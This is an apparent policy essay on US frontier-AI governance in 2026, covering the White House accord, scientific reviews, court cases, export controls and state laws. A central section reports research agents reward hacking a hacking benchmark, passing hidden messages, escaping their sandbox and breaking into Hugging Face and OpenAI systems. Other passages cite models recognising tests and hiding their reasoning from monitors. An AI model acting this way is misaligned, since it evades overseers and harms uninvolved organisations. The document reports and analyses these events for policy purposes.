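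In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking "onerous" state AI laws, and the March framework then called for Congress to make preemption permanent. But by the summer of 2026 the federal government was intervening a good deal itself. In June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for government review of some advanced AI models. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described voluntary schemes, executive actions and decisions about single companies, with few published standards. Anthropic was then negotiating with the administration over lifting export controls on the company's latest models, while other companies were working out how to comply with the review order.

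"Comply" may be the right word, odd as it is for something voluntary, because a company that has watched the government restrict a rival's models has good reason to accept when officials offer to review its own. This is hard to reconcile with the best case for general law, which depends on rules that everyone can know in advance and courts that apply them equally. Companies facing the administration often had neither and had to guess what officials wanted.

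The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, a week after Trump's UN speech. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should keep its models from hacking into other systems.
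2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Each company must form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty if it is late, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model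 safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether the Accord concedes the point

On its face, the accord is consistent with Trump's position. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He called it "morally binding", not legally binding. Praising a voluntary safeguard also doesn't imply that the law is inadequate. Someone can think the law on dangerous driving is good enough and still welcome a haulage company fitting speed limiters to its lorries.

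The president also brought the companies' leaders to the White House to promise particular safeguards, and his task force later set dates for them. If the government lacked the power to require outside audits of frontier models, his claim of 14 September was exaggerated. If it had the power and chose not to use it, the claim holds, but the administration still judged that the companies should do more than the law was making them do. Either case contradicts his statement that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs, unless having a strong president includes the safeguards he persuades companies to adopt.

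The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the administration was considering whether to do so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Biden administration collected voluntary promises from 15 companies in 2023 and called them a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden issued his executive order the month after that announcement. Trump's accord has a similar form, but he has not said that it will lead to government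 action.

There is reason to doubt that the accord can work if it stays voluntary. Its layers closely resemble the financial controls of a large American company, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The energy company Enron had all of these when it collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set legal requirements for audit committees and created a regulator for the auditors. AI auditors have no such regulator, and the accord lets AI companies choose their own auditors, so a company that wanted an easy audit could probably get one.

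The accord amounts to a concession that existing law does not secure every safeguard the administration wants, but not that Congress should fill the gap. If all six companies hire demanding auditors and act on the findings, Trump will have some evidence that self-policing works, although the companies are not acting entirely freely because they know what happened to Anthropic. If any of them hires a lenient auditor or none, the administration will have to show which of its existing powers applies.

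### Dissent among Republicans

Some of Trump's allies think existing law is not enough. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the statement used to mean AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal evaluation programme before release. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill.

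Many voters also oppose new data centres and worry about what AI will do to jobs and to their children's education. AP described AI as a political liability for Trump before the November 2026 midterm elections. This dissent has not produced a federal statute on frontier AI. Axios reported in June that members of both parties had backed a safety bill in the House, but that Congress had stalled on AI as the elections approached.

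These Republicans reject the claims about existing law and growth but accept much of what Trump says about sovereignty. Bannon has attacked global institutions for years, and Hawley's bill would put the evaluators in the US Department of Energy rather than at the UN. If they won, the United States would have binding rules for frontier AI but might still refuse to discuss them with other countries.

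## Whether the danger is near enough to require action now

Guterres treats the warnings from AI's builders as a reason to act before the danger is certain. "The cost of waiting is rising," he said in July (United Nations, 2026). Trump compared the warnings to those about global warming and rejected both. His comparison is weak because the planet has warmed, and because even a false alarm about one danger would be poor evidence about another.

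Vice President Vance made a more careful case on 14 September. AP quoted him as saying that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", although he also said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly. If the companies' motives are suspect, it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. Some such evidence exists, but less than one would like.

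### What the scientific reviews found

The Scientific Panel is one source of such evidence. Its members, who include two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly barred them from examining military AI. They published their first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The members broadly agreed on the text, but individual members did not have to endorse every point.

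The Panel's main finding was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how a model will behave elsewhere. The Panel concluded that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

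The Panel gave no probability or date for such an outcome. It also listed subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. For example, studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the Panel said that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from statutes to codes of ethics, and found little evidence of how well they work. Guterres can cite the Panel for the claim that the risks are real, but he can't cite it to show that his framework would reduce them, and Trump can't cite it to show that existing law is enough.

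The other major review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The two reviews are not independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cited the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the claim that safety assurance largely depends on the developers' goodwill.

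Both reviews appeared before the most important evidence from 2026, which came when several hundred AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The break-in started eight days after the Panel published its finding that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The trouble started in May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many copies of them as separate agents, mostly without access to the internet or to each other. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in shared company software, and by 26 May one had used the same software to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

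OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company resumed testing. The people leading the response to the crash did not know about the message board.

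The test that led to the intrusion was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% came from this group.

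OpenAI let two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used a rebuilt message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat on the test within hours but wrongly believed that the scoring system would catch them, so many tried to find out how it worked. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. The scoring system never made the check they feared, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

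The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. Axios reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first public statement that they also got into four accounts on other online services. But most of their 17,600 actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee noted that the agents had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

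Hugging Face detected the intrusion before the company responsible did. Its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real threats from noise, flagged the attack, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose models were involved. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

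By then the agents had attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Its statement that day did not mention the warnings it had missed. In August it disclosed them, called the incident a "warning shot" and said that some of its training had rewarded similar cheating. It also restricted access to the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs.

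The outside investigation gives some reason to trust the account of the agents' behaviour, because METR and Redwood took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts. However, their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, so public information on both comes mainly from the two companies.

The incident settles one question, which is whether AI agents can carry out a serious break-in that no human asked for. It is weaker evidence that such agents will cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and set the models hacking tasks, and they were trying to cheat on a test, not to hurt anyone. A sceptic could reasonably put most of it down to bad engineering. But this is reassuring only if every leading company does its engineering well, and Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models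 had also hacked real systems during testing. (What the law can do about such an intrusion is a matter for the next section.)

### How experts read the evidence

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of making better AI. If that process speeds up, governments might have weeks instead of a year to respond to a new danger.

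There are signs of such a speed-up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR studied the question with extensive access to the company's private data. But it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust, and researchers at both organisations were themselves very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

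The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight is getting more difficult because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Investigators of the July incident relied largely on what the agents had written to learn why they joined the attack. If models that wrote down less carried out a similar attack, investigators might be unable to explain why the agents took part, even if they knew what the agents did.

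The best evidence on the other side also comes from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

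A risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low by itself as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated AI research, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. METR's work therefore supports the claim that the danger had not arrived by July much more than it supports the claim that governments have plenty of time.

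Some people in the industry think the fears are exaggerated. Jensen Huang has called them overblown, but he has an obvious interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down. Clément Delangue's view is more interesting because his own company was attacked in July. Xinhua reported that he warned the Security Council against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions and said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, for instance between attackers and defenders. The July attack supports his point about access, since the agents attacked with reduced safeguards while full safeguards kept his staff from using the best models to respond.

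In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a model able to plan cancer treatment still has to retrain its doctors, satisfy its insurer and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The researchers take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

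They are probably right about most of AI's economic effects. Their argument is weaker for the kind of harm that Amodei fears, because slow institutions delay only the uses of AI that need their cooperation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having to retrain anyone or sign a contract. The July attack does support their argument about resilience, though. Hugging Face's own defences caught the agents, while OpenAI missed them for weeks despite having far more information about its models.

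The disagreement is therefore less about whether models are improving than about how soon they will be able to do catastrophic damage without human help, and whether defences will improve as quickly. No one in this debate has produced a probability that the others accept.

### Acting early or late

Governments have to decide anyway, and the Panel described their position as an "evidence dilemma", in which they need evidence to choose well but may get it only when it is too late to act. The British scholar David Collingridge similarly argued in 1980 that technologies in general are easiest to control when their effects are hardest to foresee, and that by the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on them.

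Waiting can do harm, but so can acting early. A rule that targets the wrong thing, as Biden's computing threshold arguably did, may be hard to remove because auditors who earn fees from it and any large firms that benefit from it will defend it. A treaty is even harder to change because many governments have to agree.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a government could require outside testing of frontier models now or wait a year. By then it will know enough to write a better rule, so the early rule is useful only during the first year. The early rule is worth having if

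*p* × *e* × *H* > *c* × *T*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is the yearly cost of the rule and *T* is the number of years before the government can get rid of it.

Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would do $300 billion of harm, and the rule would prevent half of that harm at a cost of $2 billion a year. These numbers are invented, although $300 billion is in the range that Amodei described. On average, the rule would save 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 billion, or $7.5 billion. It is therefore worth the cost if it expires after a year, but not if it stays in force for ten years and costs $20 billion.

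| Harm | Chance of disaster | Average saving | Net result if the rule lasts 1 year | Net result if the rule lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 5% | $7.5 billion | gain of $5.5 billion | loss of $12.5 billion |
| $300 billion | 20% | $30 billion | gain of $28 billion | gain of $10 billion |
| $30 billion | 5% | $0.75 billion | loss of $1.25 billion | loss of $19.25 billion |
| $30 billion | 20% | $3 billion | gain of $1 billion | loss of $17 billion |

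If a disaster would cause $300 billion in harm, the one-year rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above about 1.3%, and the ten-year rule only if it is above about 13%. Two people who both put the chance at 5% could therefore disagree about a rule because only one of them expects it to be temporary. Someone who thinks governments never repeal rules has a coherent reason to want stronger evidence before supporting one.

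The harm may also be irreversible. If a disaster could cost $30 trillion, roughly a year of American economic output, even the ten-year rule is worth having if the chance of that disaster is about 0.13%. If it could kill most people, as some of the people building AI believe, no later rule could make up for it, and the case for acting early is very strong even if the probability is low.

This reasoning could justify almost any rule if the imagined harm were large enough. Critics usually dispute *p*, but the Panel's findings suggest examining *e* as well, because the Panel found little evidence of how well existing instruments work. If outside testing prevented 5% of the harm instead of half, the one-year rule in the first row of the table would lose money. A safeguard can even make matters worse, as when safety filters blocked Hugging Face's staff during an emergency. A huge harm is a reason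 to look for a rule that works, but it doesn't show that any particular proposal would work.

### What each reading supports

If the employees who signed the letter are right that dangerous automated development could come soon, only rules adopted in advance would take effect in time. A government could require developers to prove that their test environments are secure, and could give officials the power to stop a training run. The United States and China would also need some way to slow down together. Even then, rules that expire unless a legislature renews them would be better than permanent ones.

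METR judged that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were limited. If that is right, governments would have some time to prepare, but they would need to know when it was running out. This supports giving independent evaluators deep access to the companies, reducing companies' power to withhold evidence, and deciding in advance which capabilities would trigger stricter rules. It doesn't support an immediate halt, but it is a reason not to rely on a company's own assurance that nothing has changed.

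If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about institutions, the best investments are in defence and institutional reform. Hospitals and power companies could get help fixing their software, and defenders could get access to capable models before an attack. Most of this can go ahead without a treaty or a slowdown.

People who think the fears are overblown have reason to favor enforcing existing law and otherwise leaving frontier AI alone, but it is hard to see why they should oppose a duty to report serious incidents. Such a duty would cost little and be easy to repeal, and if the fears are groundless, the reports would help show it. In July, Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack without knowing that it came from another American company's test.

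## What existing US law lets the government do to AI companies

At least six kinds of federal law could support Trump's claim to criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He didn't name any of them, and Congress didn't write them with frontier AI in mind.

| Power | What triggers it | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Someone intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation | Prosecute, with fines or prison on conviction |
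| Section 5 of the FTC Act | A business deceives consumers or treats them unfairly | Order it to change its practices, and fine it if it breaks the order |
| Sector laws, such as food and drug law | A company sells a product for a regulated use, such as diagnosing disease | Require approval before sale, or take the product off the market |
| Defense Production Act | The president decides that national defence needs a product or service | Make a company fill government orders first, or demand information from it |
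| Supply-chain laws | An agency finds that a supplier could sabotage or manipulate a sensitive system | Exclude the supplier from certain government work |
| Export Control Reform Act | A company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner | Require a licence, and punish exports without one |

In 2026 the government used or threatened to use the last three against Anthropic. The others are better understood and cover more of the everyday harm that AI does.

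### Hacking, deception and regulated products

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It applies to a thief who has a chatbot write his malicious code, but it places no duties on the company that made the chatbot.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies under section 5 of its founding act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users, delete the facial recognition models it had built from their pictures. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely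 shoplifters. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under section 5.

How the FTC uses its powers also depends on who runs it. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. It cancelled its order against the company in December 2025, after Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC cases that burdened AI.

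Sector regulators have the strongest powers to act before a product is sold. For example, a company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that finds tumours on X-rays. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, but its authority over a product depends largely on what the maker intends it for. If a company sells a general-purpose chatbot without making medical claims for it, patients can ask it about their X-rays even though the FDA has never reviewed it.

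A robotaxi case shows how useful a reporting duty can be to prosecutors. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its report. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Because the charge concerned the company's report, prosecutors didn't have to establish any intent behind the car's actions.

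### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and presidents have mostly used it to get supplies. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to get Anthropic's Claude models without restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either restriction. Hegseth also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and he carried out that threat.

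On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover, again without naming a law. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He then based the formal designation on two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two suits, and the courts ruled in opposite ways.

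One of the statutes dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation under this statute unlawful in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had said that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's public criticism. Lin held that the government had punished the company for its speech, and that the statute gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors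 from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She also found it odd that he had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

The other statute, passed in 2018, omits the word "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under that statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

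The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supplier needs a bad motive to be a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the statute's word "manipulate" neutrally, as skilfully controlling something, so only Anthropic's conduct counted. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, but it has reason to worry that, on the majority's reading, a supplier that openly writes a restriction into its contract and stands by it could be treated like a saboteur.

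On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

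For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defence work. The wider measures that Lin struck down could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, according to the company's unrebutted evidence. So Trump was right that the government can do serious damage to an AI company, but it used this power to punish a company for keeping two safety restrictions. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that no supplier should have a veto over military operations, but as Lin pointed out, it could have bought another company's model. The government also has this power because it is a large customer, so it could do little to a developer that sold nothing to it or its contractors.

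### Export controls on two models

The government exercised more direct control over Anthropic in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

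Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

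Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

The letter's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's two grounds: a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreigner in the world, including civilians in Canada, a scope the law firm called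 unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Commerce had said in published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to millions of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules for foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

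Rozenshtein was somewhat less critical of the government. He thought its authority was at least plausible, even though he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the customer's reason for suing.

The best evidence for Trump's claim is that one letter under export law took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours and kept Fable 5 off it for 18 days, and the company improved a safeguard and promised more cooperation. But export law is poorly suited to preventing accidents. It is hard to see how it would have stopped OpenAI's July test, which used research models that no customer had access to.

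### What the industry objects to

The administration soon got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing an export order. In late June it pressed the company to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). An anonymous AI company executive called the arrangement "a de facto European-style licensing regime". An adviser who works with the leading companies said the companies were afraid to ask the White House for clearer rules in case it retaliated.

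A former Biden official and a former Trump official made much the same complaint about the government's approach. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the Commerce Department under Biden, called it "almost vibes-based". He said the administration had no experts or preparation when a problem came up because it had earlier dismissed the risks. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the government's concerns were entirely legitimate but its reaction was excessive. Neither was a neutral observer, since both had joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

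Companies prefer rules they can plan around, and may hope to write those rules themselves, but unpredictable government power can also make the public less safe. Amazon's researchers did useful work in finding a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and the government responded by shutting the model down. The next company to find a flaw in its own model, or in one it has invested in, may hesitate to tell anyone. A published rule could set out which failures justify a shutdown and give companies a few days to fix the rest. Anthropic, which had strong reason to resent government control that month, still asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

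### Whether anyone broke the law in July

The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of the criminal power, since breaking into computers has been a federal crime for 40 years. To convict someone under the main provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors would have to prove that

1. the computers were "protected", which covers nearly anything connected to the internet
2. the access was unauthorised
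3. it yielded information, such as the private code that the agents downloaded
4. the defendant intended the access.

The two companies' own accounts would supply much of the evidence needed to prove everything except intent. An AI agent can't be the defendant, because the act applies to people and organisations. One agent's remark that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" would have been damning in an employee's email, but a company commits a crime through the people who act for it, and American law does not normally count software among them. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary for judges, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

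People can commit crimes with tools. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to crash them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to get into them. If an OpenAI engineer had told the agents to look for answers on other companies' servers, Morris's case would be a useful precedent for prosecuting that engineer. The public accounts describe engineers who set the agents hacking tasks in what was supposed to be a closed environment, so they apparently did not intend the agents to hack Hugging Face.

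Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. A prosecutor might point to the warnings OpenAI missed, but the staff who dismissed the June alert had looked at it and misjudged it. That may have been careless or even reckless, but the act punishes reckless damage only if the defendant intended the access. Congress could have set a lower standard, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which makes it a crime to pollute a river through negligence.

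The FTC might have a better case. It has long treated poor data security as unfair to consumers, and in 2015 an appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham on that theory after hackers stole guests' card details. The FTC could argue that running hundreds of hacking agents behind a weak barrier was likely to cause substantial injury, and could seek an order requiring outside checks on OpenAI's test environments. This would be a harder case than Wyndham's, because the agents harmed another company rather than OpenAI's own customers.

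As far as is publicly known, federal prosecutors had not charged OpenAI over the attack by early December, and the FTC had not filed a complaint. PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026) reports that Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, accused the administration of failing to respond adequately to the risks. It's not clear from the public evidence that prosecutors had a crime to charge. A company may have broken no federal criminal law if its software did what these agents did unprompted, even though a person who did the same would probably go to prison.

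### What federal law does not require

Developers need no federal licence to train or release a general-purpose AI model. No federal statute requires them to test a model for dangerous abilities first, or to report an incident like the one in July. The review that Trump set up in June and the audits in the White House Accord are both voluntary. Bills to require independent security audits had not advanced by August, when Trump said that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

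The president could fill part of this gap without Congress. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest models, using the government's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act. Trump could use the same power to require reports of serious incidents, though companies might challenge it in court. He revoked Biden's order. The power partly supports his argument that existing law is enough, because it shows that existing law can support some advance regulation. But unless he uses it, the FBI and Hugging Face won't get any information from it about what is happening inside OpenAI.

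### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

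A company chooses what goes into its framework, but California can fine the company for not following what it published. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, so a large developer might pay it rather than comply. The damage to its reputation from being caught could be worse than the fine.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July intrusion may not qualify. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows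 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that left each other notes during a hacking test met that description. Even a prompt report would have gone to the state rather than to Hugging Face, and the state keeps such reports out of public records.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

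Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

These laws fill much of the gap in reporting and some of the gap in testing, because companies must explain how they test their models, and Illinois will eventually require them to let an auditor check. The laws also affect people outside the three states, since a company that writes a safety framework for California has little reason to follow a weaker one elsewhere. None of them requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

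### The campaign against state laws

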